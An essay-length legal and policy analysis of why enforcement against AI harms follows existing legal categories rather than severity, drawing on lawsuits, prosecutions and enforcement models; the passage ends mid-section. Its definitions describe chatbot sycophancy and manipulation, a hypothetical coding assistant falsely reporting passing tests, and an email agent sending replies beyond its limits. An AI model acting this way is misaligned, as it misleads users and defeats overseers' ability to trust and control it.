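# Why enforcement against AI harms follows existing legal categories rather than severity

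## The failures, the enforcers and the claim being tested

Enforcement against AI harms means using the law against people who cause harm with AI systems and companies whose AI systems cause it. It includes criminal prosecutions, government lawsuits, regulators' orders and fines, and suits by people who say an AI product injured them. The United States has no general federal law on AI, and most cases there rest on an *existing category*, which is an offence or claim not created for AI, such as fraud, obscenity, negligence or public nuisance. A harm's *legal hook* is the particular offence, statute or civil claim that lets someone bring a case about it. Some harms have several hooks and some have none.

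The sexual deepfake, a fabricated image or video that shows a real person in a sexual scene, has several. In September 2026 a federal court sentenced James Strahler, of Columbus, Ohio, to 15 years in prison, as Cole (2026) reported in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. Strahler had used AI to make pornography of women he was harassing and of boys from his community, and had sent videos of one woman to her co-workers. He pleaded guilty to cyberstalking, producing obscene representations of child sexual abuse, and publishing digital forgeries, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio). Only the forgery count comes from a new statute, the Take It Down Act of 2025, which bans publishing intimate images of people online without their consent, including AI forgeries.

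It is harder to bring a case about a chatbot that flatters people. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model praised users too readily. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) conceded that it also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. For most users the harm was probably slight, such as some bad advice or a grudge that lasted a little longer. OpenAI put the old version back within days, and its account of the reversal mentions user feedback and internal signals but no court or regulator.

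### Five kinds of failure

*Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. For example, a user writes that she kept a colleague waiting out of spite, and the chatbot answers that she was right to set a boundary. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a chatbot can flatter users even while disagreeing with them, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and it replies "You did what's right for you". They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advice-givers did.

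A model can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

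*Manipulation* is influence that works by bypassing a person's reasoning or exploiting its weaknesses instead of giving reasons. A letter that a group of US state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) sent to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies gives the example of a chatbot telling a child who wants to log off that it is a real human and feels abandoned. The letter classes sycophancy as a "dark pattern", a design that subverts people's autonomy, and so more or less treats it as manipulation. But either can occur without the other. A flattering answer may not steer the user toward anything in particular, and the letter also describes chatbots telling children that they have no friends, which is manipulative but not flattering.

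*Persuasion at scale* is changing the beliefs or choices of very many people through AI conversation or AI-written messages, whether or not any statement is false. For example, a campaign might run a chatbot that talks to a million voters about a local tax and picks the argument most likely to work on each of them, without ever stating a falsehood. Each conversation would look like ordinary canvassing, but the worry is that one operator is holding a million of them.

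*Model deception* occurs when an AI system causes false beliefs in users, testers or developers in ways its developer did not ask for. For example, a coding assistant might report that all the tests passed when it never ran them. The definition leaves open whether the system intended anything. It excludes falsehoods that the developer ordered, such as those of a chatbot built to misstate a company's prices, because they are a long-established kind of wrong committed with a new tool.

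In a *loss-of-control incident*, an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as sending email or running code) acts outside the limits its developer set. For example, an email agent restricted to drafting replies might start sending them.

One conversation can contain more than one of these failures. A chatbot that insists it is human while begging the user to stay is manipulating the user and may also be deceiving them in the sense above. A lawyer will probably plead whichever part fits an existing legal claim.

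### Who enforces, and with what

Criminal prosecutors can seek prison sentences, so they must meet the highest standard of proof, beyond reasonable doubt. In most US civil cases, the plaintiff only has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. Regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission (the US consumer protection agency) enforce the specific statutes that a legislature has assigned to them. In Europe, data protection authorities enforce privacy law, and they can act against a chatbot company over its handling of personal data even when the public is mainly concerned about something else.

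| Enforcer | Usual standard of proof | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal prosecutors | Beyond reasonable doubt | Prison, fines |
| Regulators (US) | Preponderance of the evidence in civil court | Orders to stop, refunds, civil penalties in some cases |
| State attorneys general (civil suits) | Usually preponderance of the evidence | Penalties per violation, court orders to change conduct |
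| Data protection authorities (EU) | Varies by country; the authority decides and courts review | Fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher; orders to stop using data |
| Private plaintiffs (US) | Preponderance of the evidence; often a higher standard for punitive damages | Damages |

State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, can sue companies on behalf of the public over any *unfair or deceptive practice*, even when the product is new. This is the core wrong in US consumer protection law, and it covers misleading claims and conduct that causes substantial injury consumers cannot reasonably avoid. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) observes that attorneys general need not wait for AI-specific legislation because they already have these statutes.

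The December 2025 letter also applies older law to a new harm, one that few people had a word for three years earlier. The Attorneys General tie it to much older duties to warn users of risks, keep defective products off the market, avoid unfair or deceptive practices, and protect children's privacy online. They also cite criminal laws, including bans on encouraging someone to commit a crime and on giving mental health advice without a licence. They asked for 16 changes, including safety tests for sycophancy before release and product recalls where a company cannot stop dangerous outputs, and wanted commitments by 16 January 2026. The letter shows what enforcers think existing law covers, but they write only that the companies' conduct "may" break the law, and courts do not have to agree.

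Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, on 8 January 2026, before that deadline had passed. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first chatbot harm case by a state and reported that 42 attorneys general were behind the letter. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, counted ten claims in the complaint, which pleads deceptive and unfair practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The total penalty would depend heavily on how the court counts violations.

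Private plaintiffs sue over their own injuries. In 2023, Rita Chesterton, a college official in Pennsylvania, began asking ChatGPT about autism, and she went on to have about 1,600 chats with it. Her lawsuit alleges that its constant validation drove her into severe psychiatric trouble (Blackburn, 2026, *Platkin firm sues OpenAI after chat program allegedly drove woman to delusions*). Her lawyers come from the firm of Matthew Platkin, who signed the December letter as New Jersey's attorney general three months before the filing.

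### Severity, and the trouble with measuring it

*Severity* is how bad a harm is per person, multiplied by how many people it reaches. With *h* for the harm per person and *n* for the number of people,

$$S = h \times n$$

Irreversibility needs to be noted separately, because multiplying two numbers doesn't capture that a death is permanent or that an image may never be removed once it circulates.

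The formula is hard to apply. Prosecutors counted at least six women and an unstated number of boys among Strahler's victims, so suppose there were 20 in all. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so the total harm would be equal if the flattering update did each user one twenty-five-millionth of the harm that Strahler did each victim. Few people would conclude that the two cases were equally serious. Many would deny that any number of tiny harms adds up to what his victims went through, and arithmetic cannot settle that disagreement.

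Anyone who accepts the multiplication still needs a value of *h* for a flattered user. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, over eight turns, with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who got the sycophantic model ended up about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. Those are large effects for one chat, and the sycophantic model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do. But the participants were reporting intentions, so we don't know how many apologies went unmade or how many friendships ended.

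An average also hides the worst cases. The Attorneys General connect sycophantic and "delusional" outputs (their term for outputs that are false or likely to mislead, including ones that pose as human) with several deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old and a 16-year-old, and with hospitalisations for psychosis. They rely largely on press reports, which can show that a chatbot played a part but usually not how large a part. If even a few of those deaths resulted from flattery, *h* is close to zero for almost everyone and enormous for a handful of people, so the average describes neither group.

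Complaint counts also depend on whether people know they have been harmed. Women whom Strahler harassed knew that someone was harming them, and they went to the police. The participants whom the sycophantic model misled rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. People in that position rarely file a report, so any count of complaints will understate the harm from sycophancy relative to deepfakes, and nobody knows by how much. Severity estimates can support rough comparisons where the gap is very wide, but not a precise ranking.

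### The claim in three parts

The idea that enforcement follows legal categories rather than severity contains three statements that each need their own evidence: that enforcement follows existing categories, that those categories match severity poorly, and that the mismatch changes what AI companies invest in.

The claim that enforcement follows existing legal categories covers both civil and criminal law. It would be nearly trivial for criminal law alone, since prosecutors cannot charge conduct that was not a crime when it happened. Civil law is more flexible because courts can apply terms like "unfair", "negligent" and "nuisance" to new facts, so if severity drives enforcement anywhere, it should do so there.

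The claim being tested is that a harm without a ready legal category mostly goes without a successful case, even when it is serious. This goes beyond the trivial point that every AI lawsuit, like any other, has to name some legal claim. Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, reviewed 559 US federal court opinions involving AI and found something similar. Outcomes depended less on where AI had caused harm than on which harms were "cognizable under existing statutes", that is, of a kind a court can hear. But their sample includes only written federal opinions. It leaves out state-court suits such as Florida's and cases that settle before a judge writes anything, which are where attorneys general do much of their work.

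Two items already fit the claim poorly. The first is the Take It Down Act, under which prosecutors obtained a conviction within a year of its passage. Congress can evidently create a new category when it wants to, at least for a harm that closely resembles an old one. The second is the Florida Attorney General's complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT users "have lost critical thinking skills". If a court accepted that as an injury under consumer protection law, the old categories would be considerably more flexible than the claim implies. The court may never rule on that question, because the complaint pleads the loss alongside mass shootings and suicides, and a judge could decide the whole case on those.

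Even if enforcement follows the existing legal categories closely, those categories could still match severity well, since legislatures and courts built them around things that people thought serious. The gravest harms in the attorneys general's letter, deaths and the sexual exploitation of children, do fall under existing law. Any mismatch probably lies with near misses and with harms that are small per person but spread over very many people. Yu and colleagues note that negligence law typically requires actual harm, so a risk that has not yet injured anyone gives nobody a claim. Many loss-of-control incidents would be excluded for this reason.

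The statement about company investment is the hardest of the three to establish, and OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is mixed evidence for it. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI admits that it reviewed general model behaviour less rigorously than the risks it formally tracked. But those risks included help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which OpenAI tests for because they could cause severe harm, so fear of lawsuits is not the obvious explanation for the testing. In May 2025, seven months before the attorneys general wrote, OpenAI also promised to make behaviour problems grounds for blocking a launch.

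Revenue may explain more than law does about how companies handle sycophancy. In *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, Meyer doubts that companies would reduce sycophancy voluntarily if doing so threatened their growth, and the finding that users prefer flattering models suggests that it might. Meyer, a former chief technologist of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, is arguing for tougher enforcement and offers this as a judgement, without data on company spending to support it. If she is right, a company could neglect sycophancy for commercial reasons alone, and its neglect would look the same as a response to weak legal exposure. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a case in which the company's legal exposure and safety work changed while its commercial incentive stayed the same.

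## What a harm needs before anyone can bring a case

A court can sanction someone for an AI harm only if several conditions are met. Someone must notice the harm, and a law must forbid it. A person or company that can be held responsible must have caused the harm, with whatever state of mind the law requires, and the harm must be a loss that courts recognise. Someone with money and a motive must decide to bring the claim, and no immunity or speech protection can stand in its way. Some claims don't need all of these conditions. Strict liability, for example, requires no proof of anyone's state of mind, and prosecutors can often win without showing that a victim lost anything. But if a condition the claim does need is missing, the case fails or is never brought, however severe the harm.

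### Noticing the harm, and finding a law against it

A case is easier to bring when the harm leaves evidence, such as the victim's empty bank account after a scam or the image from a deepfake. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery, by contrast, leaves users satisfied. Deception by a model is also hard to notice, because it lasts only as long as the person believes it. When a model persuades people at scale, only the operator can see the full pattern.

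Even a damaging falsehood about a named person can go unseen, because a chatbot gives it to one user at a time. Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, alleges that he learned in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was tying him to a white supremacist. He also alleges that Bard's own output indicated it had been giving users falsehoods about him since October. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the Delaware ruling that let his defamation suit go ahead, summarises these allegations.

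Even after someone has noticed a harm, prosecutors can bring a criminal case only if the conduct was already a crime when it happened, a principle known as *nullum crimen sine lege*. People cannot obey a rule that does not exist yet, and a government that could invent offences afterwards could use them against anyone it disliked. The principle also means that legislatures, not prosecutors, decide what to punish. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, and Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar ban. Prosecutors could therefore use the Take It Down Act against James Strahler only for forgeries he published after it became law in May 2025. The drawback is that the first people to cause a new kind of harm may go free.

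US courts also strike down criminal statutes that are too vague for an ordinary person to follow. A legislature that wanted to criminalize manipulation by chatbots would have to say how it differs from advertising, flirting and preaching, which is difficult.

Civil law covers more harms, but it still mostly excludes persuasion that uses only true statements. American consumer law developed around deception. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) contrasts it with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which bans interface designs that manipulate users or impair their choices, so it also covers truthful but unusually persuasive offers. Consumer law is also limited to trade, so it would not cover a chatbot that persuades voters to oppose a local tax but sells them nothing.

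Sycophancy is easier to sue over, because lawyers can plead it as a product defect. That requires ChatGPT to be a product. OpenAI's filings in the consolidated California cases describe it as a "software based service", and the National Law Review notes that this description would settle the question if a court accepted it. The plaintiffs could still sue for negligence, which also covers services, but they would have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

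### Whose act, and whose state of mind

Courts can punish people and companies but not models. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that when an AI agent gets into a computer system, a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. Mike Masnick of Techdirt points out that identifying that person is the hard part. It might be the user who gave the instruction, the firm that built the agent or the company that trained the underlying model. In a loss-of-control incident, often neither the developer nor the user wanted what the agent did, so perhaps nobody chose it.

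Intent requirements make criminal cases harder to bring. Most serious crimes require that the defendant acted purposely, knowingly, or at least recklessly, which means seeing a serious risk and ignoring it. Jurors usually infer this state of mind from what the defendant did, but they can't when the harmful act is a model's output, because no human chose the words and, in most cases, no human saw them before the user did. Courts ordinarily attribute a guilty state of mind to a company through its employees, and a model is not an employee.

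A scammer who clones a voice intends the fraud, and the AI is only a tool. That is probably the main reason prosecutors can prosecute crimes that people commit with AI far more easily than harms that AI systems produce on their own.

The clearest rulings on the problem come from defamation cases. American public figures who sue over a false statement must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false claim that Walters had embezzled from a gun-rights group. The ABA Journal reported that the journalist had seen disclaimers, worked out within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and never published it. Walters argued that OpenAI knew its model could produce false statements. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly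 because he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect this particular falsehood.

Starbuck has a better argument. He alleges that he told Google about the problem in public posts in 2023 and 2024 and in two letters to its legal department in 2025, and that its AI then produced 22 false statements, including that he had committed sexual assault. Google replied that he had not shown malice. Under existing precedent, as Adams explains, malice must be "brought home" to the people responsible for the publication, so Starbuck will eventually need to show that particular people at Google knew about the problem and did nothing. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, because it was at least possible that the letters had reached such people. Delaware courts require little more than possibility at this stage, but at trial Starbuck would need clear and convincing evidence.

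If that reasoning holds, warning a company makes its state of mind much easier to prove. This helps people who can identify a specific, repeated falsehood about themselves, but it does little for users flattered by a chatbot, because they have no complaint to send.

Plaintiffs can avoid having to prove intent by suing for negligence or strict product liability. Negligence requires that the company failed to take reasonable care, and strict product liability requires a defect, though both normally lead to damages rather than prison.

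### Causation and loss

A plaintiff usually has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that it was a foreseeable result. OpenAI contests both in suits over deaths. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, the company argued that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

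Harms that are small increases in a common risk face an arithmetical obstacle. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 4% of couples separate in a given year and that a flattering chatbot raises this to 5% among its users. With ten million users it would cause 100,000 extra separations. But 500,000 of those users would separate in total, so the chance that the chatbot caused any given separation is one in five. Civil plaintiffs need better than even odds. If *R* is the risk with the chatbot divided by the risk without it, the probability of causation is

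$$P = \frac{R-1}{R}$$

and this passes one half only when the chatbot more than doubles the risk. On the statistics alone, all 500,000 would lose. Chat logs can rescue some of them, since a log may show the chatbot urging that particular person to leave. Smokers who sued tobacco companies had nothing comparable.

The plaintiff also needs a loss that courts recognise. Courts readily compensate injuries to a person's body, property or finances, but are much more wary of distress on its own. A changed opinion or an apology that someone never made is not normally a legal injury. Negligence law tends to exclude near misses, and federal courts tend to exclude them under other claims too. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue for damages in federal court over a mere risk of future harm that never came about.

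Government enforcers can bring a case without having suffered a loss themselves, but the "substantial injury" that makes a practice unfair typically means financial harm or a risk to health and safety. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025), a study of how consumer law applies to lending algorithms, concludes that the meaning of the term is still largely unresolved for lending. Its meaning is unlikely to be clearer for chatbots.

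### Free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment limits both government restrictions on speech and private lawsuits over it. Its exceptions are old categories such as fraud, defamation, obscenity and incitement. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to let judges create new exceptions by weighing the value of a kind of speech against its social cost. A law that restricts other speech because of its content can still survive if it is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest, but few such laws survive. So if chatbot output is speech, enforcement against it has to rely mainly on these categories, and severity alone will rarely justify it.

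Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In the leading case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots. The company compared the suit to failed claims that an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons had led to suicides, as Courthouse News reported. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2025), a sceptical commentary on the ruling, suggests that defence lawyers would read "at this stage" as an invitation to try again later. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) notes that the parties settled,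 so the company never had to argue the point again.

TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief that a model's output lacks the human intent and expressive purpose that make words into speech. FIRE, a free-speech group, replied that courts have always extended the First Amendment to new technologies, starting with the printing press. The fact that no employee meant what the model wrote helps companies in defamation cases, but it hurts them when they claim the output is protected speech, because it suggests that nobody was expressing anything. Companies can avoid this conflict by relying on the rights of listeners, who may want to read a text whether or not anyone meant it, and this seems the stronger form of their argument.

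OpenAI is now in the same dispute in Florida, where a widow suing over the Florida State University shooting argued in October 2026 that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

Two rulings from the summer of 2026 went against technology companies, but both only refused to suspend a law while the case continues, and neither involved a chatbot's conversation. In August a federal judge refused to block California's limits on personalised social media feeds for minors, reasoning that such a feed is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not protected speech (Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Sycophancy could be described in much the same way, though the analogy may not hold because a chatbot writes sentences rather than arranging other people's posts. In September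 a judge again refused to suspend Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", which turns ordinary photographs into nude images. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had challenged the ban but did not dispute that the state has an interest in curbing such images, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). The judge also counted it against xAI that the company had waited nearly three months to sue.

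### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so people generally cannot sue Facebook over what another user posts. The protection does not cover content that the service helped to create, even in part, and a chatbot composes its own answers. Volokh and Bambauer therefore argue in *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion of the Starbuck case, that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

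Courts have had few chances to confirm this, because AI companies have mostly not raised Section 230 as a defence. Character Technologies did not use it against Garcia, according to Fortune (2025), and none of Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's case relied on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that this is because a company that can win on narrower grounds has little to gain from risking a bad precedent. Plaintiffs also avoid the question by suing over a product's design instead of its words. A survey of the cases by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), found that courts often let these claims proceed without discussing Section 230.

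The nearest rulings concern fraudulent Facebook ads for Chinese penny stocks. In March 2026 a court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in *Bouck v. Meta* because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of the ads. Another court accepted the defence in *Suddeth v. Meta*, where the plaintiffs complained only that algorithms had amplified the ads. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the Bouck plaintiffs soon lost anyway because federal securities law overrode their claims. An earlier California ruling let X keep its Section 230 protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. These cases suggest that Section 230 protects companies when their AI sorts content but not when it writes content, although appeals courts disagree about some kinds of sorting.

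In 2026 a Munich court ordered Google to stop spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, as Glyn Moody explained on Techdirt.

Section 230 can override even a statute written for AI. California required social media platforms to take down election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, and Judge John Mendez ruled that this conflicted with Section 230 (Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*). The Minnesota ruling may have come out differently more because of how the laws were drafted than because judges tolerate laws on sexual images but not on political persuasion. Minnesota's law applies to the company whose tool makes the image, while California's held platforms responsible for what their users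 had posted.

The defence has also become less useful to the companies that do have it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026) that a company whose Section 230 defence fails early in a case cannot immediately appeal. It must normally continue with the case first, which is expensive and gives it a reason to settle.

### Who can afford to sue

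A person who has lost five dollars will not hire a lawyer. Class actions, which combine many people's claims, exist partly for this reason, and many state consumer laws also provide for minimum damages or lawyers' fees. Even so, lawyers who are paid a share of the winnings prefer cases involving a death or serious injury to cases that combine many small grievances.

State attorneys general need no client, but they have limited staff. Eight of them announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that they filed separately but used the same outside counsel, and that their complaints share long identical passages. Sharing the work presumably makes each suit cheaper. Bernard and Hendrix also think that a settlement with Meta in August may have made the states more eager to sue. Texas sued OpenAI the same month,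 alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). Most attorneys general are elected, and harm to children is easier to explain to voters than a coding assistant that misreports its test results.

### What the filters do to the expected sanction

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968) that potential offenders weigh what they would gain against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. The same reasoning can be applied to the steps above. Let *H* be the harm in dollars, *d* the chance of detection, *a* the chance that a law applies, *w* the chance of winning, and *s* the sanction per dollar of harm. The expected sanction is then

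$$E = H \times d \times a \times w \times s$$

Here *w* stands in for intent, causation and everything else that can lose a case. The invented figures below illustrate the calculation by comparing one voice-clone scam with a chatbot whose flattery costs ten million people five dollars each.

| | Voice-clone scam | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Harm (*H*) | $20,000 | $50,000,000 |
| Chance of detection (*d*) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
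| Chance that a law applies (*a*) | 1 | 0.05 |
| Chance of winning (*w*) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sanction per dollar of harm (*s*) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Expected sanction (*E*) | $3,200 | $37,500 |

The flattery does 2,500 times as much harm as the scam, but its expected sanction is only about 12 times as large. Per dollar of harm, the scammer can expect to pay 16 cents and the chatbot company less than a tenth of a cent. To make them bear the full cost, a court would have to impose $12.50 per dollar of harm on scammers who are caught and about $133 on the company.

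The result is very sensitive to the last factor. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation from OpenAI. If a court counted each of the ten million flattered users as one violation and imposed the maximum, the penalty would be $100 billion. The expected sanction would then be $750 million, or 15 times the harm. A judge is unlikely to do this, but how a court counts violations can matter more than whether a law applies. The five-dollar figure is also a guess, and it leaves out whatever users gain from a chatbot they enjoy.

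Becker's analysis suggests raising penalties where detection is rare, since a larger fine costs the state less than more police. That works only if the offender can pay. Steven Shavell, a law and economics scholar, addressed this limit in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which compares lawsuits after a harm with safety rules set before it. He argues that liability works better when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and that it saves money because courts act only when something has gone wrong. He argues that regulation works better when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when the company would probably avoid being sued because the harm is spread thinly across many people, appears late or is hard to trace.

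Flattery and persuasion at scale almost exactly fit Shavell's description of harms that escape suit, and the damage from a severe loss-of-control incident could exceed any company's assets. Both are reasons to favour regulation. But AI developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which is a reason to favour liability. Shavell concluded that society should often use both liability and regulation.

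### Can broad standards catch new harms?

Many lawyers would object that the chance of a law applying to flattery should be much higher than 0.05. Legislatures and judges made standards such as "negligent" and "unfair" broad because they could not list every future wrong. Dickinson (2026) defends this view in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that general-purpose law is as ready for today's technology as it was for earlier technology, and that rules written for one technology tend to be brittle and favour established companies.

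Recent cases give the objection some support. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in April 2026 that the state could sue Meta for unfair practices over Instagram features allegedly designed to make children use it compulsively, and a California jury had found Meta and YouTube liable in a similar case the month before (Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*). Plaintiffs could rely on the law of unfair practices and negligence, though neither was written with Instagram in mind. But the verdict came some 15 years after Instagram launched in 2010, and it concerned mental illness in a child, a harm courts had long recognised.

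A broad standard also helps with only one of the filters. If the law certainly applied to flattery, *a* would rise from 0.05 to 1 and the expected sanction in the example would be $750,000. That is still only one and a half cents per dollar of harm, a tenth of what the scammer faces. Plaintiffs would find it just as hard to prove causation and a recognised loss. Under the Federal Trade Commission's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial, but emotional harm ordinarily does not. An enforcer would therefore do best to look for money that flattered users lost, such as subscriptions they kept paying for or bad investments that the chatbot had praised.

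## How recorded AI harms compare with court cases

If existing legal categories determine which AI harms reach court, the mix of harms in court should differ from the mix of harms that happen. Nobody has a complete list of either, so researchers approximate the cases with judges' written opinions and the harms with an *incident database*, a public collection of reported AI harms compiled mainly from news stories.

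### What federal judges write about

In April 2026, Yu and Hutson searched the US government's official archive for federal court opinions that mention artificial intelligence in the first ten pages, and found 727. One researcher read them all and discarded 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute, leaving 559 dated from 2006 to 2026. The team identified seven topics by reading small batches of cases together, then used GPT-5 to sort the rest. On a sample of 50 opinions, GPT-5's labels agreed closely with human labels (a kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

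The paper's topic shares are based on two different totals, 559 and 469. The table below uses 559, which matches the counts in the paper's text. The last column gives the nearest category in the AI Incident Database, which relies on volunteer submissions, and that category's share of recorded incidents.

| Topic | Opinions | Share of 559 | Nearest incident category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI used in court proceedings | 217 | 38.8% | None given |
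| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% | Devaluation of human work (0.2%) |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% | No single match |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% | Privacy and security (7.7%) |
| Harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% | No single match |
| Justice and equity | 22 | 3.9% | Discrimination and unequal performance (14.9%) |
| Anti-competition | 18 | 3.2% | None given |

The largest group mostly involves people who filed AI-written documents in court. In one typical case, a woman suing United Airlines improperly used AI to answer a motion. Few people would call this the gravest harm AI causes, but it meets almost every condition for enforcement. The judge sees the document, knows who filed it and can impose a sanction without waiting for anyone to sue.

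Intellectual property comes second, and many of those cases are business disputes. In 57 of the 135 opinions, one owner of an AI system sued another, often over a patent or trademark. Companies can afford these lawsuits, and patent and copyright law already gives them grounds to sue.

The sample misses state-court suits, early settlements and most prosecutions. Most prosecutions are missing because most defendants plead guilty, as James Strahler did, which leaves the judge no contested question to write about. The search also missed disputes in which the judge wrote "algorithm" or "automated decision system" instead of "artificial intelligence".

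### Harms with no matching kind of case

Two large groups of incidents have no clear counterpart among the court opinions. Failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26.4% of the incidents that Yu and Hutson compared. Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, the group where most persuasion at scale would belong, makes up 8.5%.

Incident categories describe what a system did, while legal categories describe what a plaintiff can claim, so the same event can have a different name in each list. A category that appears in only one list may therefore still have matching cases in the other. In one case that the study files under harmful conduct, the plaintiffs alleged that a railway had relied on AI track monitoring instead of physical safety measures such as fencing. An incident database might well have called that a system failure. The League of Women Voters of New Hampshire sued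 over robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice, and the study files the case under consumer protection because the claim rested on a telephone marketing statute. The plaintiffs could not have used that statute if the same fake message had appeared on a website.

Discrimination cases are also less scarce than they first appear. Discrimination and unequal performance account for 14.9% of incidents but only 3.9% of opinions. Much of this gap comes from the 352 opinions about court filings and intellectual property, which have little or no counterpart among the incident categories. Without them, justice and equity accounts for 22 of 207 opinions, or 10.6%. The search terms may explain some of the remaining gap, since they could miss a suit over a biased hiring tool that refers only to an algorithm.

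The way plaintiffs argue better supports Yu and Hutson's conclusion that outcomes depend on which harms existing statutes recognise. People harmed by an AI system often sue over an earlier step, such as how the company collected data or advertised the product, because they have a clearer legal claim there or can recover fixed damages. An Illinois statute lets people sue a company that collects their face scans without consent, and 23 of the 25 opinions on biometric systems involved privacy. By contrast, plaintiffs who claim unconstitutional discrimination must prove intent, which is very hard when an opaque model made the decision. In *Force v. Facebook*, the plaintiffs argued that Facebook's algorithms had recommended content linked to terrorist attacks. The court held that Section 230 barred the claims, so it never decided whether the algorithms had caused any harm.

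An unauthorised face scan is much less serious than a terrorist attack, so these examples fit the claim that legal categories matter more than severity. But the study does not report win rates by topic or rate the severity of harm in any of the cases, so its conclusion is based on an informed reading of the court opinions rather than on measurement.

### How often an incident leads to legal action

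Comparing two lists gives only proportions, so it is better to trace what happened after each incident. Xiao, Zou and colleagues did this in *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) for 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a volunteer-run repository of controversies over AI and algorithms. They used GPT-4 Turbo to identify the responses to each incident from summaries and linked news articles, and its results matched those of human coders 87% of the time.

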